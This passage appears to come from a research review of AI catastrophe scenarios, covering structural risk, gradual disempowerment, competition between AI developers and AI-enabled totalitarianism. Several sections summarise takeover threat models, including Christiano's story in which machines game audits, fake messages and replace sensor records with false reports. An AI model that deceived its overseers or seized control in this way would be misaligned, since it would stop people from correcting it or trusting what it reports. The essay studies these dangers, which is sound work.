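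Shulman extended the objection to governments. The United States, its allies and China together had a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of its AI industry. They had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. AI advisers would only have to be honest to warn these governments' leaders of their own imminent deaths, and there were few enough powers to make a bargain feasible. He thought the situation would be more like avoiding nuclear war than cutting carbon emissions, though he allowed that this could change if AI enabled small firms or countries to match the great powers.

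One commenter replied that leaders might trust AI systems that were loyal but bad at bargaining, and that such systems could sincerely recommend threats that end in war. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand the decision to such incompetent systems, or that capable AI would fail to forecast the danger. Critch personally estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He gave at most about 3% to a world takeover by a single power, which reverses the usual order of concern.

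Shulman's argument is strong against the ending Critch chose, but much weaker against the 2025 version, in which people may lose influence without dying. Every leader has a reason to prevent a massacre that honest advisers can see coming. A leader has far less reason to act, and may even benefit from the change, if advisers can report only that ordinary people's share of income fell by another percentage point in a year when almost everyone got richer.

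### Similar events, different cause

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Outer alignment here means choosing a training target that reflects what people want. In the story, machine learning systems run factories, design new ones and advise investors. People can't follow the details, so they judge by results. In some early accidents, an automated financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and drones in a war game let a city fall but fake the messages coming out of it. Each time, people add audits, cameras and satellites, and train the systems to do well on these checks too.

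People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Regulations and treaties seem to work, though nobody understands them anymore. Eventually the machines seize the sensors and data centres and replace the records with reports that everything is perfect, and people end up dead or powerless.

The story extends the failing repairs in Christiano's 2019 account to a whole economy, and much of it resembles the production web. But Christiano said that it was about machines that are all misaligned, not helpful machines whose interactions went wrong. He didn't offer it as a forecast, and he made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he really expected.

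Shah thought that both stories depended on failures of alignment and coordination, and that neither story would remain plausible if people largely solved either problem. Critch agreed. He had also accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in his story, so the production web is poor evidence for the strongest form of D6, that disaster can follow even if every AI system does what its operator wants. It does support a more modest claim, that competition can lead owners to settle for AI they know to be imperfectly aligned. This claim is easier to believe, and it still means that inventing a good alignment method isn't enough if companies lose money by using it.

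### The version of 2023

Russell later helped revise the story. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) called for analysis at many scales at once and said that treating humanity and its machines as single units was not enough. They classified large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. In their first type, diffusion of responsibility, no one institution is mainly to blame. Examples include the production web and the flash crash, which took more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes before people reversed the damage.

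In the 2021 version of the story, the companies aimed roughly to maximise production, and Christiano had asked where such a goal would come from if no owner held it. In *TASRA*, the software instead learns to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human executives. This origin is more believable, but it places the fault partly in the individual systems, where Christiano had said it was.

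The ending is also less certain. In the best case, people manage to shut the web down but endure decades of hardship and possibly famine. Otherwise they may end up at war with the automated companies, or die before they can organise a defence. If a united humanity could still stop the web, the web isn't prepotent by the 2020 definition. The danger is then the one Critch and Krueger had set aside, that people could save themselves but don't agree in time on when and how.

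Critch and Russell wanted algorithms to be regulated much as food and drugs are. The United States requires tests of those products because shoppers can't detect hazards such as a trace of lead in a meal. Companies might have to report their use of computing power as they now report their use of money. But auditors who examine one company at a time could miss a harm that arises between companies, so Critch and Russell thought humanity would eventually need one or more institutions able to observe how computing systems interact worldwide. Whoever ran such an institution would hold considerable power.

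## Structural risk, or harm from incentives

In 2021, Critch connected his story of an accidental war to structural risk, a term Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. The article appeared on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, when Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science and Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI. They complained that analysts sorted almost every danger from AI into misuse, where someone uses it unethically, or accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one person who should have behaved better, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer.

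Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and environment AI creates, not mainly from one accident or one malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word from social science, where "structure" means the situation in which people act. Their test is whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person or organisation had behaved differently. If so, the important cause lies in the situation. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

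Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways in 1914 as a historical example. Armies mobilised by train on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although many of the decisions that led to it were defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

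### Causes in both directions

AI can change the strategic environment, and by 2019 analysts had worked out this effect best for nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by making sure it could retaliate afterwards, which is why it hides missiles in submarines and moves them around on land. Better sensors, and AI that interprets their data, might let a rival track those missiles and destroy them all at once. A government that fears this has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself.

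A war that started this way wouldn't be an accident in the usual sense, because the tracking system found the submarines as its makers intended. "Misuse" doesn't fit well either, because navies have always watched one another's ships, and the rival need not have planned an attack. The possibility of one is enough to create the pressure. The fighting might not involve AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't claim to know how plausible the scenario was, but it illustrates the concept even if submarines turn out to be very hard to find.

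The environment also affects how people build AI. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

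Within a country, legislatures and courts can change such incentives by regulating an industry or making firms liable for deaths. No comparable authority exists above countries. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If every government reasons like this, each will hold back only as long as it trusts the others to do the same.

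### Dafoe's wider picture of catastrophe

Dafoe used the idea in a 2020 essay to argue that people worried about existential risk were looking at too few scenarios. He wrote that a superintelligent machine escaping control would be sufficient for a catastrophe but not necessary. AI might instead arrive as a varied population of systems and automated companies, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, tank warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, which are hard to blame on any one person.

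The choice of scenario affects what people should do. If the main danger is that a laboratory suddenly builds a superintelligence, it makes sense to concentrate on the few laboratories that might do so. If the danger comes from many directions, the field needs historians, economists and diplomats, and has to prepare them before anyone knows the exact problem. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from building assets such as expertise and credibility, and the rest from its findings.

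Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, develops the essay's examples into four clusters of extreme risk. Under inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism, he describes how AI could weaken the position of workers, and with it the relative equality that supports democracy, while surveillance and autonomous weapons make totalitarian rule more robust. Another cluster is great-power war, which could follow if automated systems escalate a crisis faster than people can manage it. Under control, alignment and political order, he relates controlling AI to the old political problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties answerable. Societies have only patchwork solutions to that problem, as military coups show, and AI would make some of these organisations more powerful. The fourth cluster is value erosion from competition.

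Some of the clusters are more structural than others. When a dictator buys a surveillance system to oppress people, that can be described as ordinary misuse. Incentives matter most in Dafoe's accounts of war and value erosion, where people may do harm because they fear what a rival will do.

Dafoe uses an all-pay auction to estimate how much danger two rational leaders would accept in a race for AI. In such an auction, both bidders pay what they bid but only the higher bidder wins the prize; here, the bids are risks of war. In the textbook version, each side's private value for the prize, *v*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with value *v* bids *v*²/2, so the average bid is 1/6, a third of the prize's average value of 1/2. Dafoe then supposes that leaders think the gain from winning, relative to the present, would be as large as the loss from nuclear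 war. On that assumption, they would accept about a 33% chance of nuclear war on average.

That figure depends on the assumed stakes. Leaders who valued victory a tenth as much would accept a risk of about 3%. But the model also assumes that leaders understand the game and can see the risks their rivals take. Dafoe thinks a real race could be much worse, because leaders may be overconfident, care about honour, or believe that their own side is the careful one. Similarly, an all-pay auction can raise far more than the prize is worth, because some participants realise too late that they should have stayed out.

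### Which societies survive competition

Dafoe had written about the underlying mechanism before he turned to AI. In a 2015 article he defended a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society and develops partly by its own logic. Many scholars object that people choose which technologies to build and how to use them. Dafoe thought both sides could be right at different scales. He proposed that, at the largest scale, military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last, a view he called military-economic adaptationism.

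For example, a king may ban firearms because they threaten his nobles, but a neighbour who adopts them can conquer him. After a few centuries, most surviving kingdoms have firearms and the kind of army that goes with them, even if few of their rulers wanted either. Bostrom's argument about digital minds is similar, but it concerns uploads instead of countries. *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) returns to competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states. In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states.

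The handbook chapter applies the mechanism to AI, calls it value erosion, and lists safety, privacy and equality among the values at risk. One example comes from talking points Mark Zuckerberg prepared for Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Parents pay more for safe car seats, so manufacturers compete to make them. The argument applies only to the part of safety, or of any other value, that doesn't also help a competitor win. For advanced AI that part could be large, because many of the people who would suffer from a disaster are not the developer's customers.

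Dafoe also considers the objection that competition and technology have accompanied long improvements in human life. He replies that earlier technological revolutions, such as the adoption of farming, did not obviously make people better off. The gains of the last two centuries may have depended on industrial machines making human labour more productive, and on educated, free workers being especially useful in a knowledge economy. National power then required citizens' support. He writes that AI could reverse the trend if it greatly reduces the value of human labour and the authorities' need for that support.

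Those two conditions are D1 and D2, the premises that AI can replace people and that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Dafoe stated them together a few years before "Gradual Disempowerment" and attributed the process to competition, which is D3. He also observed that remote and autonomous weapons let a commander do without officers who might refuse to shoot civilians, a point that belongs to the argument about coups. But he gave value erosion only about a page and said its mechanisms needed much more work.

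### When a firm cuts its safety work

A firm that cuts safety tests to keep up with its rivals is a hard case for the concept of structural risk. Suppose five firms all skip some tests, giving each a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%. If one firm restores its tests and eliminates its own risk, the chance only falls to 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%, and it may fall less if customers move to the other four. In a market with a single firm, the same reform would remove the whole risk. If we judge a risk by how much one actor could reduce it by behaving differently, the risk from cutting tests is largely structural in a crowded market but hardly structural in a monopoly.

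The Uber crash gives a mixed result on this test. If one engineer had refused to disable the brake, a colleague might have done it, but the pedestrian would probably have lived if the company had kept it on. Market pressure explains why the company was tempted to disable the brake, but it didn't make the death inevitable.

Some firms may not notice that they are cutting corners on safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind three technological disasters and argues that they may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice". On this account, a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves. If that is right, stronger regulation of competition wouldn't be enough, since some of the structural causes lie inside the firm.

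### A perspective or a third box?

Other writers soon used the term for a separate kind of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side. Clarke and Whittlestone thought this invited confusion, and in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) they presented structure mainly as a perspective on any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger and how much improving those incentives would reduce it.

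Clarke and Whittlestone found two groups of cases using the structural perspective. In the first, incentives lead people to build or use AI dangerously, as at Uber. In the second, AI contributes to a harm that need not directly involve AI, such as a nuclear war or the growth of monopolies. Both groups overlap with older labels such as misuse. For example, researchers who publish a language model to build their reputations may help someone spread misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. But Clarke and Whittlestone thought that some stories of gradual loss of control, including Part I of Christiano's "What failure looks like", could happen without malice or incompetence. They also considered the perspective essentially the same idea as Critch's robust agent-agnostic process.

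Clarke later doubted that the category was worth having. In a comment under the post, he wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural if it comes "mostly" from incentives, but nobody has said what "mostly" means. He had come to find the extra abstraction confusing.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. He objected that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, when in his view the people responsible should have known better, and some did. He also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. Most people are somewhat selfish, he wrote, and will accept a little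 existential risk for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah replied that the words have the opposite effect when a company releases a product. People call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but he still worried that talk of accidents makes people think the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

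Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wanted to keep some word for disasters that an AI's makers didn't want. He said newcomers often assume that an AI could kill everyone only if somebody told it to, even after he has explained many times that he means something else. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover every case. If two countries each order their AI to win a war and the fighting wipes out humanity, both systems have followed their instructions, and he wouldn't necessarily call either country a bad actor.

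Much of this dispute confuses who deserves blame with what would reduce the danger. An engineer who knowingly disables a brake can be reckless and also easy to replace with someone equally reckless. The legal scale Krueger included, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident, is more useful for assigning blame than the word "structural". The structural perspective is more useful for deciding how to reduce the danger, because it shows when punishing the engineer would change little.

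Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, kept the category and divided it further. In "antecedent structural causes", a social condition comes before the danger from AI. For example, programmers customarily publish their work openly, which could spread an unsafe model before anyone had found its faults. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first, as when algorithms that select social media content gradually change what people believe. In "deleterious feedback loops", social conditions and technology reinforce each other. Kilian admits that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, since nearly every case leads to further interactions. Companies built the social media algorithms to compete for attention, for instance, so one could equally well put market pressure first in that case.

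One of his cases resembles the 2025 worry. Businesses and governments have incentives to hand complex decisions to AI, giving up a little control each time. He fears that as the systems learn from the results of their own past choices, people will consider a narrower range of options. People's influence might shrink as a result, but a government that still employs people who understand the decisions could widen the range again.

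### No route to permanent loss

Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk on almost any definition. It can happen without anyone intending harm or any system malfunctioning, and changing one firm's behaviour would do little to prevent it. The structural perspective also supports D6, that aligning each AI with its operator is not enough. David Johnston, a commenter on Krueger's post, wrote that solving the alignment problem seems to address accidents but not structural risk.

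"Structural" describes how a harm comes about, not how long it lasts. A war over vulnerable submarines would be sudden, and a government can break up a monopoly or restore privacy by law. Even value erosion, the nearest of Dafoe's clusters, lacks most of D5, the claim of irreversibility. He writes that competition could lock in undesirable values but doesn't explain what would stop people from changing them later. Selection among states can explain why a country that neglects its citizens might outgrow one that doesn't, but not why the citizens could never recover their influence or why the countries couldn't agree to limit the contest.

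Zwetsloot and Dafoe were fairly hopeful about such agreements, and pointed to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Dafoe suggested that value erosion might be easier to manage than a sudden catastrophe, because people would have time to observe it and coordinate, though they might also fail to pay attention until it was too late. Kulveit and colleagues gave a reason to expect the worse outcome, which is that the people who would have to demand an agreement have less and less to bargain with.

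## Rule by a small group that controls advanced AI

Competition can take power away from people without anyone intending it, but a small group might also take power on purpose. Bostrom included this in his 2002 list of existential risks as a "repressive totalitarian global regime". A small group that controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals might use it to form a world government. If the superintelligence appeared suddenly and was strong enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". Bostrom classed this as a "shriek", an outcome in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.

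Bostrom gave "substantial probability" to shrieks, a class of futures that stop short of extinction, but not to the totalitarian regime in particular. He tried to rank the shrieks roughly by likelihood. He put first a takeover by one person whose mind runs on a computer, who keeps improving their own intelligence until they far surpass everyone else and then perhaps prevents others from uploading themselves. A superintelligence with faulty goals came second, and the totalitarian regime third.

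Bostrom's passage on the totalitarian regime is only two short paragraphs long, and it attributes the group's victory over the rest of the world mainly to the machine's strength. Bostrom didn't say how the group would get hold of the machine, or why colleagues and governments would let the group do so. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, later divided the problem into two steps. A regime first has to gain dominance over much of the world, and then has to entrench itself by eliminating rivals, resistance and change. Writers before 2023 generally said more about the second step.

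In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one of several competing projects could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. If its leaders controlled the AI, they could decide what to do with the world. As a remedy, he proposed the "common good principle", which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Developers give up fairly little by accepting this principle while nobody knows who will win, but others may be unable to enforce it after one of them has won.

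### Why earlier tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan drew on history in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), having already published highlights on Econlib (2005). He reserved the word "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature, which requires terror on a huge scale because people don't want to change. The main regimes of this kind were fairly short-lived, and Caplan asked whether they were bound to fail or just unlucky.

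Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler had no serious opponents at home, and Caplan saw every reason to think Hitler would have stayed in power for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors relaxed the terror. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated, and six years later the Soviet Union broke up.

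Caplan thought that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to go on accepting the harm they caused, not because the systems had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders had lost faith in the system largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials knew the most about the outside world.

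A dictator could protect his successors from such doubts by closing the borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But a closed country can't borrow ideas from abroad, so it falls behind and may eventually become easy to conquer. Caplan thought a totalitarian regime could escape this dilemma only if no free countries were left, because a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

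| What ended or softened a regime | Example | What could remove it, in Caplan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by another state | Nazi Germany | A world government |
| The leader's death | Stalin, Mao | Drugs or treatments that extend life |
| Doubters among the successors | Gorbachev | Brain scans, genetic tests, drugs that make people docile |
| Freer countries to compare with | The West during the Cold War | A world government, or a world divided among a few totalitarian states |

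Surveillance is missing from the table because Caplan thought it would add little. The later Soviet leaders had kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Their real problem was the secret sceptics inside the party, whom cameras wouldn't expose.

AI is also absent except in a footnote, where Caplan answers Bostrom's 2006 suggestion that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the leader from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expected a world government to begin democratically if it began at all, perhaps as trading blocs grew into political unions, as in Europe, or as an international environmental agency gradually gained power over national economies. Fear of global catastrophe would encourage this, so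 he warned that people who want the world to unite against such threats might be creating a worse one. His warning applies directly to Bostrom's hope that a singleton could control evolution.

Caplan explained where a world state might come from, but not how it would become totalitarian, saying only that it might "decay" in that direction if humanity was unlucky.

Caplan's history also casts doubt on the 2025 claim by Kulveit and colleagues that even monstrous regimes tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs. His evidence suggests that rulers could starve the population quite safely, and that letting a sceptic reach the top of the party was much more dangerous for them. This fits the argument about coups better, since Forethought also emphasised that a ruler depends on the people immediately around him and might one day replace them with AI. But the evidence is thin,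 since Caplan himself counted the collapse of the entire Soviet bloc as basically a single data point.

### Five percent in a thousand years

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people think. He gave a 5% chance that one will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents remain free to decide how to use the screening, and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

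These figures don't fit together well. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state can't be more than 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. Yet Caplan also wrote that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the total should be above 12.5%. He could answer that a loose federation of countries would count as a world government but not as a single country. He admitted that the numbers involved a lot of guesswork, and they mainly show that his worry depended much more on political unification than on any particular technology.

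### A company or country with one will

Caplan's dictators lost ground because closed, centralised societies are bad at growing. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) gave a reason to expect the opposite once AI can do people's work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Dai first asked why companies stop growing. In many industries, large firms have an advantage because they can spread their fixed costs over more sales. But their employees have their own aims. They hide information, pursue promotions and have to be monitored, and the cost of this rises faster than the number of people involved.

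As an invented example, suppose each worker adds $100 to a firm's daily output and each pair of workers costs the firm 10 cents a day in friction. A firm with *n* workers has about *n*²/2 pairs, so it earns 100*n* − 0.05*n*² dollars a day. Earnings peak at 1,000 workers, because each additional worker costs more in friction than he adds in output. If friction falls to a thousandth of its former level, the best size becomes a million workers.

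If every worker is an AI system that tries to do what the chief executive wants, the friction from conflicting aims almost disappears. Dai thought companies could then become far larger, and that the most efficient arrangement might be for copies of one AI to run everything. Some governments might anticipate this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under a single AI, perhaps one that answers to a supreme leader or a small group. Countries that refused to do the same would lose the competition unless they had some other advantage.

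This would remove the check Caplan relied on most. If the centralised country grows faster than the free ones, its officials have no richer neighbours to envy. Dai's argument also resembles Forethought's claim that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a ruler needs, because an AI aligned with its owner's aims won't refuse an order.

Size creates a problem of knowledge as well as one of conflicting aims. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among people who know their own local conditions. Loyalty alone doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfectly loyal factory manager has to find out what is happening on the factory floor and pass it on. AI might be much better at this than human planners.

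Dai's account gives governments a motive to centralise and doesn't require a coup. He didn't explain why owners would give up their existing companies, or how the AI would come to serve the leader personally instead of the law. The second gap is more serious, because a national AI that answered to a parliament and the courts would be just as free of internal friction.

### Who gets to the top

Dai's argument applies to any leader, kind or cruel. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, thought the leader's character could make a large difference. They were concerned with people who score very high on at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own benefit, narcissists have an inflated self-image and crave admiration, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists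 enjoy causing pain. Althaus and Baumann saw clear signs of these traits in Hitler, Stalin and Mao. People with these traits often want power badly, and some of the traits may help them get it, especially during a revolution or other instability.

Advanced AI would give a malevolent person much more power. Althaus and Baumann imagined Stalin with an AI that did as he wished and a digital copy of his mind that never died. They also saw a less obvious position of power in some proposals for aligning AI, in which developers use feedback from a person, the "human in the loop", to train increasingly capable systems. That person could have an enormous influence on the future, so they wanted developers to screen candidates for malevolence. Because a clever candidate would lie on a questionnaire, they hoped that brain imaging might eventually provide a test that is harder to cheat.

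Even a good test for malevolence would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidates for high office are dangerously malevolent, and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 malevolent candidates and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged candidates would be dangerous. That error rate might be acceptable for a job with many qualified applicants, but less so in an election, where voters may want the person the test rejects. Althaus and Baumann also worried that governments would use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

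They acknowledged that their evidence was weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did more good. Political instability or extreme ideology might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. Comparing leaders of autocratic regimes gives some support to their view that personality matters, since Gorbachev inherited much of the system Stalin had built and behaved very differently.

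Althaus and Baumann say more than Bostrom about how dangerous people rise within existing institutions. But they write only that a malevolent person or a small group "might manage to obtain control of Earth", without explaining how anyone would get from high office to world domination. Screening for malevolent traits also wouldn't help against someone with an ordinary personality who seizes power because he believes his country needs him.

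### Is democracy a fad?

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, came nearest to the arguments of 2025. Ben Garfinkel first published the essay on his blog in February 2021 and thanked Allan Dafoe, who had made a similar point about the value of labour, for their conversations. His reasoning can be set out in six steps:

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and dictatorship was the normal form of government for nearly all of that time. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries.

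How far democracy spreads depends partly on how hard elites resist it. Their resistance depends on what they stand to lose by accepting democracy and what they stand to lose by refusing it.

G3. Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy and more to fear from standing in its way.

G4. Machines will eventually do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, so human labour will lose almost all its value.

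G5. Elites will then have little to fear from refusing democracy, and more to lose by accepting it.

G6. Democracy will therefore probably become less common.

G1 is a reason for caution even if the rest of the argument fails. Trends that last two centuries often reverse, as witch-hunting in Europe did when it took off around 1500 and almost vanished by the early 1700s. A reader objected that the choice of period matters, because many anthropologists think humans lived in fairly egalitarian bands for most of their existence, before states existed. Counting those bands would make autocracy the recent development, and counting only industrial countries would also make democracy look more normal. A historical average therefore can't settle the matter without some theory of what causes democracy.

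Garfinkel took his theory of why industrialisation made elites more willing to accept democracy from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a farming society, the rich own land, which the poor can easily divide among themselves if they win the vote. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialisation also makes refusing reform more dangerous, because workers live close together in cities, where they can organise, and a strike in one industry can disrupt many others. Industrial elites also need educated workers and mass armies, a point that Kulveit and colleagues later made about governments.

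G4 requires almost complete automation, because partial automation can raise the demand for workers. Garfinkel gave the example of an economy that makes only cheese sandwiches. If machines make the cheese, people will want more bread to go with it, so demand for bakers will rise. If machines also make the bread, workers will have nothing left to do.

G5 then follows fairly naturally. Nobody can gain anything by striking or refusing conscription, and automated systems might suppress protests more effectively than police officers do. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few live on investments. Voters would then have good reason to demand radical redistribution, since the rich could no longer claim to have earned their income. The rich would gain nothing by paying for schools.

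Garfinkel suggested that automation could also help democracy. If the economy becomes vastly richer, an elite might hardly miss half of its wealth and so fear redistribution less. Machines that count votes and enforce the law could protect democratic institutions from meddling, though they could protect dictatorial ones equally well. He also admitted that he hadn't read much about democracy. He first estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in proper democracies in a thousand years, then lowered it to 65%. Both estimates are conditional on at least a million people still existing and largely governing themselves.

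Garfinkel's argument is weak because the part of the theory he uses explains why elites grant democracy, whereas his forecast requires them to take it back. One commenter argued that these are different processes, since the people, parties and armies of a well-established democracy have adapted to it, making it fairly resistant to coups. Garfinkel doubted that this would protect democracy for centuries after the original conditions had gone. He may well be right, but he didn't describe how a seizure of power would happen, which would require somebody to cancel an election or ignore a court and others to let it happen.

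Dai also asked why automation should lead to dictatorship instead of rule by a fairly large class of owners. He suggested his post on economies of scale as a possible answer, since the advantages of size could reduce many owners to a few. Together, the two arguments contain much of the 2025 case. G4 is D1, the premise that AI can replace people. G2, G3 and G5 apply D2, the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them, to democratic government. Automated suppression of protests anticipates C2, the premise that AI can do the work of a ruler's supporters. Dai adds D3, the competitive pressure to adopt AI. Neither argument includes a plan of attack like the ones Forethought described, with secret loyalties or a leader who demands obedience from military AI.

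*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that modern democracy depends on unusual conditions that may not last.

### Does it matter who is in charge if nobody is?

All these scenarios assume that somebody can control the AI. People who thought alignment might fail saw the question of who would control a superintelligence as secondary, because one with the wrong goals would frustrate its operators' plans whether a dictator or a parliament was in charge. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay doubted, on similar grounds, that there would be any gap between full automation and the end of human supremacy. Garfinkel agreed that his analysis does not hold if people lose control. Rohin Shah found Dai's argument quite compelling, but only on the assumption that developers can build AI that does what its operator wants.

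The force of this objection depends on how likely people are to solve the control problem. Suppose that if the makers of the first superintelligence can control it, there is a 30% chance that somebody uses it to seize power. If the chance that they can control it is only 10%, the risk of an AI takeover is 90% and the risk of a human seizure is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, which would make control the first priority. If the chance of control is 80%, the risks are 20% and 24%, so a human seizure is more likely than an AI takeover. Progress on alignment reduces the risk of an AI takeover but increases the risk of a human seizure, unless people also limit who can direct the AI and for what purposes.

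The objection is also about superintelligence, which a would-be dictator may not need. The elites Garfinkel describes only need machines that can do ordinary work and put down a protest. People might control such systems for years before anyone builds one they can't control.

Who leads an AI project also affects the risk of losing control of the AI. Althaus and Baumann expected malevolent leaders to take more risks and ignore more warnings, which would make their projects more likely to build a misaligned AI. For example, if a reckless leader lowered the chance of keeping control from 80% to 60%, the risk of an AI takeover would double from 20% to 40%, even if he never used the AI against anyone.

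## Power and misuse in the AI governance agendas of 2016–2019

Bostrom and Garfinkel, who both wrote about rule by a small group, also contributed to the early documents of AI governance, the study of how institutions and incentives shape the way people build and use AI. The field began small. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe, who was still drafting a research agenda, said that almost a dozen people had recently come together at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to work on AI governance.

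The documents differ in whose abuse of AI they consider. One kind is misuse by outsiders, such as a gang that could use AI to rob strangers. Another is abuse by governments, which could use it to find and jail their opponents. A third is seizure by developers, where the executives of the company that built the AI could use it to take over the government. Precautions against one can make another easier. For example, if a company keeps its best model to itself to keep it away from gangs, its executives gain an advantage over everyone else.

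### Outsiders, and a limit of five years

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gave the fullest early account of misuse by outsiders. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors, including Dafoe, Garfinkel and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. It defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and divides it into threats to digital, physical and political security.

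Much of the argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concerns a trade-off between the scale of an attack and its quality. A fraudster can send the same crude email to a million people, or he can research one victim and write to her posing as a friend. The personal message works better but takes skilled labour. If AI does the research and the writing, he can send a million personal messages. People without those skills can also attempt such attacks, and attackers can target victims who were previously not worth the effort.

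Physical attacks may also become harder to trace. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a cleaning robot enters a ministry's car park and joins the ministry's own robots of the same brand. It sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches her and explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop where the buyer paid in cash.

Brundage and colleagues also expected some people to become more willing to attack if they didn't have to see their victims. Even military drone operators, who still watch their targets and pull the trigger, often suffer post-traumatic stress. Not seeing their victims could also make it easier for soldiers to obey an order to fire on a crowd.

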